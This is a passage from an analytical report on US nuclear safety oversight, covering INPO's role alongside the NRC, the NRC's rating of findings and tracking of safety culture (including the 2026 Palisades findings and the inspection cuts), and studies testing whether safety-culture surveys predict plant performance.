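Another worry is that INPO's directors run the companies it judges, and those companies fund it and lend it staff. INPO's council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry can only advise. Place answered that the chief executives on the board expect INPO to be demanding. Rees's argument gives them a reason to want that, and Pate's letter showed that he was willing to offend a member. But peers are better at noticing a plant that has fallen behind the others than a mistake they all make, such as the industry's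 confidence about nozzle cracking before 2002.

Rees thought that INPO's rise depended on the NRC. Companies cooperated with INPO partly because they expected the NRC to be harsher. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) considered INPO as a model for the oil industry, much as *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) later did for AI. The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it, and Peach Bottom supports that conclusion.

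INPO does work that the NRC mostly avoids, such as evaluating a company's headquarters every six years, but it does not claim to replace the agency. The two can come to rely on each other too much. Place said that the NRC gains confidence from knowing that INPO is working on a problem. That confidence is reasonable if INPO is right, but at Davis-Besse both were wrong. The NRC's planned cuts to inspections would make INPO's work more important, and might weaken the threat that makes companies listen to INPO.

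### Have plants improved?

US plants run far better than they did when INPO began. Ellis told the oil spill commission that a typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum annual output in the 1980s and about 91 per cent by 2010. He also said that workers' routine radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level, and that automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year per reactor to none at the average reactor. That "average" was probably a median, because StoneTurn (2011), a consultancy, put the rate at 0.36 a year per reactor, or roughly one every three years.

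INPO reported at the end of 2024 that the median plant was available to produce more than 93 per cent of its possible output, excluding losses outside its managers' control. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* says the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025. But sudden shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. In January 2025 INPO said its goal of halving the number of consequential events by 2030 was "proving to be challenging", although Place said a year later that the industry had beaten its target every year.

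INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but many other things changed in the same decades. The NRC imposed extensive new requirements after Three Mile Island. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) links better safety to the industry's loss of the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since 1954. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits protesters, who had to learn enough engineering to find each plant's faults. Even NEI, the industry's trade association, lists INPO as only one cause, alongside the operators, a strong independent regulator, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the largest risks. Companies also gained experience with their reactors and closed some of the worst ones, which raised the average. After several states opened their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, many owners earned money only when their reactors were running.

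The figures can't separate these causes because every US operator joined INPO at the start, so there are no non-members for comparison. Several of the figures also measure reliability more directly than safety. A reactor that runs without interruption for two years may be in excellent condition, or its staff may have put off a necessary shutdown, as the staff at Davis-Besse did.

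## How does the NRC oversee culture at reactors?

No NRC rule requires a questioning attitude, so inspectors can't cite a plant for lacking one. Instead, when they find that a company has broken a requirement, they record what kind of organisational weakness contributed most. If the same kind of weakness keeps appearing at a plant, the NRC tells the company, and may eventually ask it to assess its safety culture.

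The NRC oversees safety culture as part of the Reactor Oversight Process, the programme for inspecting and rating operating reactors that it introduced in April 2000. The previous system had included broad judgements of how well a company managed its plant. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a staff paper for the commissioners, says that people had come to see that system as inconsistent and highly subjective. The NRC wanted the new process to rest on specific failures that inspectors could document, and on how much each one mattered for safety.

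### How inspectors rate a failure

Two resident inspectors work at each operating plant, and specialists visit from the NRC's regional offices. Together they carry out the baseline inspections that every plant receives, however good its record. Companies also report figures every quarter, such as how often a reactor has shut down suddenly.

Only some of what inspectors notice becomes a formal finding. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a guide for operators, explains the steps. Inspectors first ask whether the company failed to meet a requirement or standard, and whether it could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If both are true, they decide whether the failure is "more than minor". The company must still correct a minor violation, but the NRC normally takes no further action. A failure that is more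 than minor becomes a finding, and the NRC gives it a colour for its safety significance, from green (very low) through white and yellow to red (high).

The colours determine how closely the NRC watches the plant. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual chapter that took its present form in May, each plant belongs in one of five columns:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
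|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the company discovered itself | Baseline inspections |
| 2 | White results | Adds an inspection of the causes and the company's response |
| 3 | One yellow result | Adds a broader inspection |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | Adds its most extensive inspection and oversees an improvement plan |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Does not allow the plant to run |

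Green findings never move a plant out of the first column. They make up about 99 per cent of all findings, according to the NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025), a report to Congress. So almost everything the NRC learns about culture from its tags comes from failures it considers barely significant individually.

### One finding at Palisades

The Palisades plant in Michigan is a recent example. It closed in 2022, and its new owner, Holtec International, later decided to restart it instead of dismantling it. In early 2026 the reactor held no fuel, and workers were upgrading the machinery that moves fuel in and out. Part of that machinery sits in a pit contaminated with particles that emit alpha radiation, which is dangerous mainly to people who breathe the particles in.

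On 11 February, maintenance workers entered the pit to work on its floor. The plant had based the job's precautions on a contamination survey from the previous September, which had not covered the floor. Two days later, a technician measured the floor and found contamination about 250 times the highest level in that survey and 13 times the level at which the plant's instructions required work to stop.

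The workers in the pit wore respirators, but people on the floor above did not. Radioactivity in the air there reached seven times the plant's limit for stopping work on the first day and nearly 13 times on the second. The plant's procedures required staff to clear the area, warn the people in it and take another air sample. Staff did not clear the area or warn anyone, and they took the samples about eight and sixteen hours later. They also did not report either episode in the corrective action programme. A monitor in the room could have given an earlier warning if it had detected alpha radiation.

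Three NRC radiation specialists learned of the readings by talking to staff and watching the work. In its report of 31 August, the NRC concluded that the company had broken its own procedures and several NRC rules, and could have foreseen the problem. It considered the failure more than minor because air samplers on several workers' clothing indicated unplanned doses of more than 100 millirem. It classed the failure as green because nobody exceeded a legal limit, which is 5,000 millirem a year for most radiation workers. The NRC treated the violations as "non-cited", so it did not fine the company.

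The inspectors then assigned the finding to "problem identification and resolution", one of three *cross-cutting areas*. The other two are human performance, which covers how people do and manage their work, and the safety-conscious work environment. The inspectors explained that the plant had not run a corrective action programme "with a low threshold for identifying issues". This wording nearly matches one of the attributes that INPO and the NRC share, so the inspection report included an expectation that the NRC can't enforce.

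A second finding from the same visit concerned the plant's use of workers' air samplers. Since the start of January, 29 samples had exceeded the level at which procedures required staff to calculate a dose, but staff had not calculated any. They had marked some of the samples as cross-contaminated, using a worksheet that no procedure described. One sample, from housekeeping work, indicated 690 millirem. The staff may have been right about some of the samples, but they had settled on blaming the measurement, like the people at Davis-Besse who kept changing clogged filters. The NRC assigned this finding to human performance because staff had not followed procedures.

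### When findings become a theme

Until this year, inspectors chose a more specific label from 23 *cross-cutting aspects*. Since 2014, these had matched attributes in the vocabulary the NRC shares with INPO. Around 2010, the NRC could identify a theme at a plant after four findings with the same aspect in twelve months.

The NRC now counts findings only by area. A theme exists when a plant has at least 20 findings in human performance, or at least 12 in problem identification and resolution, within twelve months. The two Palisades findings therefore add one to each total. The plant could have ten more findings like the first in a year without meeting the threshold for a theme.

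The threshold is much lower for the work environment. A single finding is enough if it affected more than one person. So is a *chilling effect letter*, in which the NRC tells a company that its workers may be reluctant to raise concerns, or official notice of serious discrimination against a worker who raised concerns. The NRC looks back over 18 months for these cases because such problems take longer to develop and correct.

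The change from 23 labels to three came out of the ADVANCE Act of 2024, in which Congress told the NRC to look for more efficient ways to inspect, including in the cross-cutting programme. In its 2025 report, the NRC said the simpler system would be more consistent, save both sides time deciding which label fits, and still provide enough data to follow trends. The commissioners approved the change on 26 January 2026, though the NRC's voting record shows that three of the five had disapproved of some part of the package that contained it.

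The broader labels lose useful detail, although choosing one aspect out of 23 was a matter of judgement and two inspectors could reasonably have disagreed about the air samplers. Suppose that inspectors traced four findings in a year to staff going ahead without evidence that it was safe. Under the old rule, those findings made a theme, and the company could tell from its name what to work on. Under the new rule, they are a fifth of the number needed for a theme called "human performance", which could equally consist of findings about unclear procedures and poor supervision. Inspectors still explain their choice in each report, so someone could find the pattern by reading all the reports, but no longer from the count alone.

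A theme has few immediate consequences. The NRC reviews the findings twice a year and reports any theme to the company in its assessment letter. If the same theme appears in three consecutive reviews, the agency normally opens a *cross-cutting issue*. If the issue is still open at the next review, normally at least 18 months after the first letter, the regional office may ask the company for a safety culture assessment. If these steps fail, senior NRC officials may raise the issue with the company's board of directors, but none of these actions moves the plant to another column.

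### What the NRC changed after Davis-Besse

The new system included cross-cutting areas from the start, but the NRC assumed that a weak culture would show up in findings and performance figures before it became dangerous. That assumption proved wrong at Davis-Besse, which received only green ratings while acid corroded the reactor's lid. In 2004 the commissioners told their staff to address safety culture more fully, and the changes took effect in mid-2006.

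Staff rewrote the cross-cutting aspects to match a list of safety culture components, and added the option to request an assessment when a problem kept recurring. They also added culture to the extra inspections for plants with performance problems. For a plant in the third column, inspectors now checked whether the company had considered safety culture as a cause. For a plant in the fourth column, the NRC expected the company to commission an outside assessment, and inspectors also examined the culture themselves.

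The manual distinguishes "independent" from "third-party" assessments. Staff from another of the company's plants can carry out an independent assessment if they have no authority over what they are examining. A third-party assessment requires people from outside the company. The difference matters because staff from another plant still work for the same executives, whose behaviour may be part of the problem.

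The 2006 changes gave the NRC a way to act on culture at a plant that was already performing badly. They were less help with a plant like Davis-Besse, which had no serious findings until someone discovered the hole. The agency could notice such a plant only if green findings accumulated or somebody there spoke up.

Two decisions in 2026 affect when inspectors look at culture. In January, the NRC decided that several white results would no longer move a plant into the third column, so fewer plants should reach the columns where culture is examined automatically. In May, however, the NRC (2026) revised its instructions for second-column plants to give inspectors who find a cultural problem guidance on starting a special inspection of the work environment.

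### When workers go to the NRC

Anyone can report a possible safety problem or wrongdoing to the NRC, which calls the report an *allegation* until the agency has established whether it is true. Workers usually make allegations after raising a concern inside the company, or because they are afraid to raise it there. NRC staff decide whether to inspect the matter themselves, refer it to the agency's investigators, or ask the company to look into it. They try to protect the person's identity and to tell the person what they found.

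The NRC can fine a company that retaliates against a worker for raising concerns, but it can't reinstate a dismissed worker. A worker who wants the job back has to complain to the Department of Labor.

The NRC also learns about a plant's culture from allegations. A series of them from one department suggests that people there do not trust their managers or the company's confidential concerns programme, even if each technical complaint is minor. Regional offices therefore consider the number and nature of allegations when they judge whether a problem with the work environment is isolated. But a low number of allegations, like a low count of problem reports inside a plant, is ambiguous, because workers may be too frightened to contact the NRC.

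In 2016 the NRC sent the Tennessee Valley Authority a chilling effect letter about the operations department at its Watts Bar plant, whose staff run the reactor. Such a letter concerns what workers believe would happen if they spoke up, and it doesn't require proof that a manager retaliated against anyone. Fear of retaliation is enough to keep workers from reporting a problem to someone who could act on it.

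### The Palisades letter

The NRC (2026) used the same term when it announced its 13 October letter to Holtec about the chilled work environment in two departments at Palisades. The departments are supply chain, which buys the plant's parts, and quality assurance, which checks other people's work.

The letter accompanied the NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026). Between 20 July and 3 September, three inspectors, including the manager of the agency's safety culture programme, examined records, watched people work and interviewed staff. The NRC sent them after receiving information from its baseline inspections and from unspecified "other avenues". These probably included allegations, since the agency uses this type of inspection to follow them up.

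Although the inspectors had found no violations, the NRC asked Holtec for more than an ordinary green finding would require. Holtec's plan for the independent evaluation had to cover how the company would maintain acceptable performance in the meantime, whether other departments had the same problem, and how it would tell whether its remedies worked. Holtec also had to address how well its corrective action and employee concerns programmes worked. If the NRC had waited for a theme to become a cross-cutting issue, it might not have asked for an assessment until 2028 or later.

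The NRC was confident that the problem would not affect the restart, citing other safeguards such as supervision, cooperation between departments and independent checks of work. This is partly reasonable, since the plant has other defences against a bad part if a parts buyer stays silent. But quality assurance is one of those independent checks, and if its staff hesitate to report what they find, the safeguard is weaker than it looks on an organisation chart.

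The inspectors also reported that people at Palisades were "universally" committed to safe operation, followed procedures, and knew to pause when uncertain. Six weeks earlier, the agency had reported that staff repeatedly exceeded the stop-work limits for airborne radioactivity and failed to follow the procedures for measuring doses. Both reports could be true, because the radiation failures happened in the winter, and by summer the company had investigated their causes and begun reviewing risky jobs in advance. It is still hard to reconcile "universally" with two such recent findings.

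Opponents of the restart were less reassured. NEIS, an Illinois group that campaigns against nuclear power, described three serious issues at the plant in its press release of 20 October, *"Nuclear Amateur Hour" Results in Trifecta of Problems* (2026). It stressed that Holtec had specialised in nuclear waste and had never run a reactor. A company without its own experience depends more on employees who will tell it when something looks wrong, though inexperience isn't the same as a bad culture, and a new operator may be less complacent.

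The restart has continued. According to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026), workers began loading fuel at the end of August. The company paused loading in September when a fuel assembly tilted after the loading machine released it. By 30 November workers had finished loading and put the reactor's lid back on. The plant was in "cold shutdown", with fuel in the reactor but no chain reaction and the water below boiling point. Palisades would be the first US reactor to return to service after a shutdown that was meant to be permanent.

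### Fewer hours and fewer findings

On 25 March 2026, five days after the radiation specialists finished at Palisades, the commissioners voted to cut the baseline programme at all large reactors. They were responding to the ADVANCE Act and to Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump had told the NRC in May 2025 to revise its oversight so as to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". In their paper, the NRC's staff estimated the effect at a typical site with two reactors:

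| Subject of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year after |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Corrective action, performance figures and events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The total falls by 38 per cent. The last subject, where hours fall by half, matters most for culture because it includes the inspections of how a plant finds and fixes its own problems. Staff had proposed abolishing the two-yearly team inspection of corrective action programmes. They argued that it had produced none of the 12 white findings under that procedure in the past decade, and that inspectors were more likely to find serious problems during their daily work.

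The NRC's commissioners kept the team inspection but cut the team by two members, reduced visits to one every three years and limited the inspection to the corrective action programme. Staff had planned for resident inspectors to monitor the work environment, with a special inspection like the one at Palisades if the residents or an allegation raised doubts. The commissioners also scheduled a new engineering inspection every three years, rather than annually as staff had proposed, so the final totals may differ somewhat from those in the table.

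The same vote raised the threshold for a finding. In general, a failure now counts only if it had some actual effect. For safety equipment, that usually means the equipment did not work or the plant could no longer assume it would. If a mistake only reduced the margin of safety, or could have made equipment less reliable later, inspectors should treat it as minor. The new criteria took effect on 18 May. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* tells the public to expect fewer documented findings of very low significance, and stresses that companies must still correct every violation.

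This probably means the NRC will also learn less about culture. Inspectors assign cross-cutting areas only to findings, so a failure they classify as minor adds nothing to the count. With fewer hours and a stricter standard for what counts as a finding, they should record fewer findings, but the thresholds for a theme are still 20 and 12. A plant whose culture stayed the same would therefore become less likely to reach them. In January the commissioners told staff to reconsider the thresholds or propose another objective method, but the manual issued in May uses these numbers. The staff paper lists a possible effect on cross-cutting issues among the disadvantages.

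The failures that no longer count may also be the most informative. Someone who skips a check on a pump that turns out to work shows the same habit as someone who skips it on a broken one. The outcomes differ only by luck, but the new criteria cover mainly the second case.

### Has better performance earned less inspection?

The NRC bases its case on 25 years of figures. Events that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage have become about 60 per cent less frequent since 2000. Sudden shutdowns have fallen by about half, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than green has been about 70 per cent lower since 2015 than before. Over the whole period, baseline inspection hours fell by only 7 per cent. The staff concluded that inspection had not kept up with the improvement, and that much of the work produced little. They kept two resident inspectors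 at every plant and still covered every subject.

Plants achieved these substantial improvements under the old level of inspection, so the figures can't show how the plants will perform with less. A regulator should sometimes be able to inspect less as an industry gets safer, but the staff acknowledged that they could not calculate how many hours effective oversight needs. Some of the fall in serious findings came from changes to the security criteria and from new equipment, which can make a mistake less dangerous without making it less likely.

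The NRC has reduced inspections for good performers before, including Davis-Besse. Staff acknowledged that their own proposal to cut inspections could cause inspectors to miss hidden problems and take longer to notice early signs of decline. Palisades is another reason for caution. The agency justified the cuts partly by citing strong radiation protection practices, but its specialists had just found that staff at Palisades did not know how contaminated the plant's floor was. However, Palisades was coming back from closure, so this finding is weak evidence about other sites.

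The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, had objected to the wider programme before the vote. Its *Fission for Algorithms* (November 2025) argued that governments were weakening long-established nuclear safety standards to get electricity to AI data centres sooner. The argument is mainly about motives and pressure on regulators. It is a good reason to examine the NRC's evidence closely, but it doesn't show that these particular hours were preventing accidents.

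The commissioners told staff to review the effects of the inspection cuts by December 2028, to study how the cuts interact with other changes to the rules, and to restore inspections if safety declines significantly. After the 2028 review, staff will also consider whether to update the NRC's agreement with INPO. But the review will depend partly on inspection findings, and the cuts will reduce the number of findings whether or not plants get worse. Sudden shutdowns and serious equipment failures will be more reliable evidence, but they tend to appear later than the habits that cause them.

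### Dissent inside the NRC

The NRC also has procedures for its own staff to disagree, called the Differing Views Program. Employees can refuse to concur with a draft and explain why in writing, and the managers responsible have to answer. If they object to an established position, they can submit a differing professional opinion for a panel to consider.

In the ADVANCE Act, Congress asked the NRC to consider updating this process so that a disagreement would affect decisions and schedules in proportion to its safety significance. In 2025 the NRC reported that it had improved its procedures to make decisions faster. A trivial objection shouldn't hold up a licence for months, but somebody has to decide how significant an objection is before the agency has fully examined it. People who think a risk is small will tend to think an objection about it is minor too. The NRC had a similar problem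 with the burden of proof at Davis-Besse.

The sign-off sheet on the staff paper shows that the NRC's Region III, which oversees both Palisades and Davis-Besse, did not concur with the oversight cuts. Its formal objection concerned the higher bar for findings. Headquarters considered the objection and went ahead, and the commissioners received both the objection and the response before they voted. The NRC published the rest of the paper but withheld those two documents, so people outside the agency can't tell why the region objected or how well headquarters answered.

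## Can safety culture be measured, and does it predict safe operation?

NRC inspectors infer a plant's safety culture mostly from its failures. Plants and researchers also try to measure it directly, mainly by surveying staff. These surveys measure fairly well how staff see their plant. In the largest US study, plants with higher scores had fewer sudden shutdowns and fewer problems of several other kinds, both in the same year and the next. The link is modest, though, and nobody has been able to test whether it holds for serious accidents, because there have been too few.

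### What each method can see

Assessors mainly use surveys, interviews and focus groups, observation, and document review. The assumptions at the bottom of Schein's model are hard to identify with any of these methods. *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions* (Branch and Olson, 2011), a study for the NRC, concluded that observers can't readily see some of the most powerful parts of a culture in people's behaviour, and that individuals don't describe them reliably.

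The crew with the valves, whose second worker signs for each check without looking, would appear differently under each method:

| Method | What assessors might learn | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Whether the crew trust their managers and feel free to report problems | The skipped check, because the crew believe they work safely |
| Interviews and focus groups | The crew's belief that the second check is for beginners | Whatever people are afraid to say or no longer notice |
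| Observation | Whether the second worker walks over to the valve | What the crew do when nobody is watching |
| Document review | Whether the forms are complete and the procedure is clear | Whether anybody looked at the valve |

Surveys are cheap, reach many people, and allow comparisons between departments and years, but the answers depend on how people interpret the questions. When assessors for the Department of Energy (2020), which owns US nuclear laboratories and clean-up sites, asked people what safety culture meant to them, the great majority talked about worker safety. Someone who agrees that "safety comes first here" may be thinking of workplace injuries rather than reactor accidents.

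Designers can catch some of these problems by listening to people as they fill in a draft survey. Siegl, Clarke and colleagues, in *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory*, did this with 14 employees and contractors when developing a British survey. Participants kept saying that their answers about "leaders" would depend on which leaders the question meant, so the researchers wrote separate questions about senior leaders and line managers. On a five-point scale, workers later gave their line managers 4.28 for behaving consistently with what they say about safety, and senior leaders 3.59.

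The result also depends on who answers. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, a paper on surveys and interviews at US organisations, reports that managers almost always see the culture more favourably than the people doing the work. A plant where managers respond at a higher rate than technicians will therefore look better than it should.

The Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Safety Culture Survey Methods and Interpretation* (2024) found that the surveys at Idaho National Laboratory fell short of being scientifically sound in some ways. The contractor that runs the laboratory had not formally documented how it developed and analysed its surveys, and had not recently carried out a fuller assessment to go with them. It tried to compensate by discussing the results self-critically, which is sensible but can't make up for badly worded questions.

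Interviews and focus groups can uncover the reasons behind a score. *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, suggests focus groups of six to twelve people for exploring what a team believes, and private interviews for sensitive subjects. Both take time and skill, and a few dozen conversations may not represent a plant of several hundred people.

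Observers can compare what the procedures require with what people actually do, but their presence can change how people behave. INPO's teams visited Peach Bottom repeatedly without finding the sleeping operators. An assessor's presence doesn't change existing documents, and the minutes of a management meeting may show how executives weighed a repair against a deadline. But people write many documents knowing that an auditor will read them.

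The British regulator advises organisations to begin with a survey, pick out the low scores, and use other methods, such as focus groups, to explain them. This is an efficient way to find out why staff are unhappy, but it is less likely to find complacency, because complacent staff give high scores and the follow-up covers only low ones.

### Monitoring panels

US plants combine all these methods in a full assessment every two years, which INPO has required since Davis-Besse. The assessors are independent of the site to varying degrees. NEI calls the result a "snapshot", and its guidance, NEI 09-07, describes how plants should watch for changes between assessments.

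In the standard version, a monitoring panel of middle managers meets three or four times a year. Its members sort recent evidence under INPO's ten traits, discuss what it shows about the culture, and report to the plant's senior managers, who hold their own discussion at least twice a year. Plants may merge the two groups.

Most of the evidence comes from the corrective action programme. NEI tells panels to read a selection of the programme's reports, since a plant produces far more than a panel could read. It recommends paying special attention to reports in which staff sound angry or frustrated, or doubt that managers can fix a recurring problem, which a count of reports would not show. Panels also look at letters from regulators and evaluations by INPO and the plant's insurers. Allegations, harassment claims and disputes over discipline may go straight to senior managers because they are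 confidential.

The first panels found the work difficult. People struggled to set thresholds for coding the data, according to notes from the 2010 *Public Meeting on NEI 09-07 Pilot*. One group of senior managers didn't use the numerical worksheet because they found the data hard to interpret. By 2014, NEI was warning plants that too much data can easily overwhelm the process. It also conceded that nobody can measure culture "entirely objectively".

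A panel's main advantage is that it combines evidence from departments that don't normally share it. At Davis-Besse, different people dealt with the clogged coolers, the rusty filters and the acid on the lid. A panel that discussed all three at one meeting might have asked whether they had the same cause. But its members would have been managers who had already accepted a separate explanation for each. NEI expects the NRC's inspectors and the company's review board, which is outside the plant, to challenge a panel that has stopped being self-critical.

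### The 2010 survey of US plants

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) is the most thorough test of whether survey scores correlate with safe operation. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC, and Koves worked for INPO, which owns the survey data.

The survey ran from June to August 2010. The researchers invited a random sample of about 100 people at each site, 6,333 in total. Of these, 3,031 replied and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. They came from 63 of the country's 65 operating sites. One site was missing because of a clerical error and the other because it was already running a different survey before a review of its organisation. Slightly more than half of the people invited didn't reply, and they may have held different views from those who did.

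Participants rated 110 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. Half of the responses produced nine groups, or factors. The researchers dropped 50 statements that were repetitive, confusing or unrelated to the rest, and checked the remaining 60 against the other half of the responses. The nine factors were:

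- management commitment to safety
- willingness to raise concerns
- decision-making
- supervisors' responsibility for safety
- questioning attitude
- safety communication
- personal responsibility for safety
- prioritising safety
- training quality

Eight of the nine factors overlap heavily. Sites that scored well on management commitment, for example, almost always scored well on decision-making too. The survey therefore seems to measure mainly how well people think of their plant and its managers. The exception is personal responsibility. Its statements were about the respondents themselves, such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", and the average answer was 6.54 out of 7. When nearly everybody strongly agrees, the answers can't distinguish good plants from bad ones.

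### What the correlations mean

Morrow and colleagues correlated each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 or −1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly. Most correlations here are negative, because plants with higher scores tended to have fewer problems. Correlations in parentheses are not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced them.

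| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden unplanned shutdowns | −.37 | −.27 |
| Allegations to the NRC | (−.21) | −.36 |
| Inspection findings with any cross-cutting label | −.39 | (−.20) |
| Findings labelled human performance | −.28 | (−.12) |
| Findings labelled problem identification and resolution | −.37 | −.27 |
| Open cross-cutting issues | (−.23) | −.26 |
| The NRC's level of oversight | (−.23) | −.30 |
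| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −.27 | −.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −.36 | (−.22) |
| Output lost to unplanned events | (−.11) | −.31 |
| Industrial accidents | (.01) | (−.25) |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. For sudden shutdowns in 2010, −.37 squared is about .14, so the survey accounts for about 14 per cent of the differences between sites. The rest is due to other things, including luck. For 2011 the survey's share falls to 7 per cent.

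Suppose the sites were split into a better and a worse half by survey score. If survey scores were unrelated to shutdowns, 50 per cent of the better half would also be in the better half for shutdowns. With a correlation of −.37 it would be roughly 62 per cent, and with −.27 about 59 per cent. That could help the NRC or INPO decide where to look first, but it is a poor basis for judging any one plant.

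### Colleagues disagree more than plants do

If colleagues at a site share a culture, their survey answers should be more like one another's than like those of people at other sites. They are, but only slightly. For the overall score, Morrow and colleagues report an F statistic of 3.71, which compares the variation between sites with the variation within them. With about 46 respondents per site, this means that about 6 per cent [(3.71 − 1) ÷ (3.71 + 45)] of the variation in individual answers lies between sites, and the rest lies between people at the same site.

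A site's average is much steadier than one person's answer because individual differences largely cancel out. Its reliability is (3.71 − 1) ÷ 3.71, or .73, so if the researchers had surveyed a different 46 people at every site, the new averages would have correlated with the old ones at about .73.

The survey is precise enough for research on the whole industry, but a plant can learn only a limited amount from its own score. The sites' true averages typically differed by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, and chance differences in who answered could move one site's average by about as much in either direction. So the survey could separate the best-scoring plants from the worst, but could not rank two plants near the middle. The large differences within each site also fit Schein's view that a company has several safety cultures. An average hides these differences, so it can miss a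 single bad department, which may matter most.

### How far to trust the results

The pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 22 correlations in the table, 13 are significant, when about one would be expected if culture scores were unrelated to performance. The measures overlap, so these are not 22 independent tests, but 21 of the 22 correlations are also negative.

Each correlation is imprecise, however, because there were only 63 sites. The true correlation with shutdowns, estimated at −.37, could plausibly be anywhere from −.13 to −.57. Some of the more specific results didn't last. Training quality had the strongest correlation with shutdowns of any factor in 2010, at −.46, but by 2011 it had weakened to −.09.

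The 2010 results are hard to interpret because the researchers surveyed staff in the summer but counted shutdowns over the whole calendar year. A sudden shutdown in March, for example, may have led staff to rate their plant lower in July. The 2011 results avoid this problem because the survey came first. But worn-out equipment could cause bad years both before and after the survey, and staff who know about it could give their plant low ratings. Morrow and colleagues did not adjust the 2011 results for each plant's record in 2010, and they say their study can't show that culture caused anything.

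They also tried predicting each measure from all nine factors at once. The results look much more impressive this way. The factors account for 48 per cent of the variation in the next year's allegations, for instance. But nine predictors will always fit 63 sites to some extent. Even nine columns of random numbers would account for about 15 per cent on average. A standard adjustment removes this advantage, and leaves these shares for 2011:

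- allegations, 39 per cent
- chemical impurities, 15 per cent
- lost output, 11 per cent
- industrial accidents, 10 per cent
- sudden shutdowns, 6 per cent
- the other six measures, 4 per cent or less

Only the results for allegations and chemistry were statistically significant. The link with allegations came largely from the questioning attitude factor, which had the most consistent results in the study. In both years, more people took allegations to the NRC at plants where staff thought their colleagues were slow to identify and report problems. But the same analysis implies that, other things equal, plants where staff believed safety took priority over production had more allegations. That makes little sense and is probably due to the heavy overlap between the factors, which is a reason not to read much into any one of them.

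Several of the 11 measures also depend on someone's opinion. An inspector who has heard that a plant is badly run may be readier to see a cultural weakness behind a finding there. Survey scores and inspection labels could then agree because both reflect the plant's reputation. Shutdowns, lost output and water chemistry are much harder to influence in this way. In the year after the survey, they correlated with its scores at −.27, −.31 and −.45. These correlations seem to be the best evidence in the paper that survey scores help predict how a plant will run.

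Another reason for caution is that INPO owns the data, so outside researchers can't easily check the analysis. Both organisations behind the paper had also spent years promoting safety culture and presumably wanted it to succeed. Still, the authors published the weak results alongside the strong ones and called their findings exploratory.

### Other studies of nuclear sites

An earlier analysis for the NRC linked safety culture to human performance without using a survey. Joe and Blackwood (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, took allegations as a sign of how free workers felt to speak up inside their plant. They compared these with the NRC's records of human performance problems at 64 sites from 2001 to 2004. In each pair of years, sites with more allegations had more human performance problems the next year, even after allowing for how many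 they had already. In most pairs, sites with more human performance problems also had more allegations the next year.

Joe and Blackwood allowed for the earlier record, which is an advantage over the 2010 study. But allegations and recorded problems are not independent, because an allegation can bring in inspectors who then find problems to record. Joe and Blackwood's statistical model also assumes that the counts are fairly even across sites. In 2010, allegations averaged six per site, but one site had 66. If the earlier figures were similarly uneven, the results are less certain than they appear. They called the analysis preliminary.

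British results are similar. Lee's *Assessing safety culture in nuclear power stations* surveyed staff at three stations with a 120-item questionnaire and found 28 factors. Of these, 24 correlated with at least one of nine criteria, well above the ten or so expected by chance with nine comparisons per factor. But three stations are too few to show whether stations with better cultures are safer.

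*A Literature Review of Safety Culture* (Cole, Stevens-Adams and Wenner, 2013), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research lab, called the relationship between culture and safety performance "tenuous at best". It found that few studies had tested the relationship, and that most of those hadn't examined whether efforts to improve a culture had any effect. The analysis of the 2010 survey, published a year later, did test the relationship, but it couldn't test the effect of improvement efforts because the researchers surveyed each plant only once.

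Cole and colleagues also pointed out that most assessments describe how employees see their workplace at one moment, without showing what this means for the future. There is no agreed way to combine the parts of an assessment to decide whether a plant's culture is good if, for example, it scores well on communication and badly on decision-making.

A more recent study examined a contractor that cleaned up nuclear waste for the Department of Energy and surveyed its workforce in 2017 and 2020. Researchers compared the scores on INPO's traits with 29 of the contractor's own performance indicators. Two of the researchers explain the work in *Interpretive Guide to "Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance indicators"* (King and Hammond, 2023). Scores improved between the surveys, and higher scores were associated with better handling of safety concerns, more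 accurate classification of problems and better emergency response. The researchers warned that the same efforts to improve culture might indirectly worsen the work environment in other respects.

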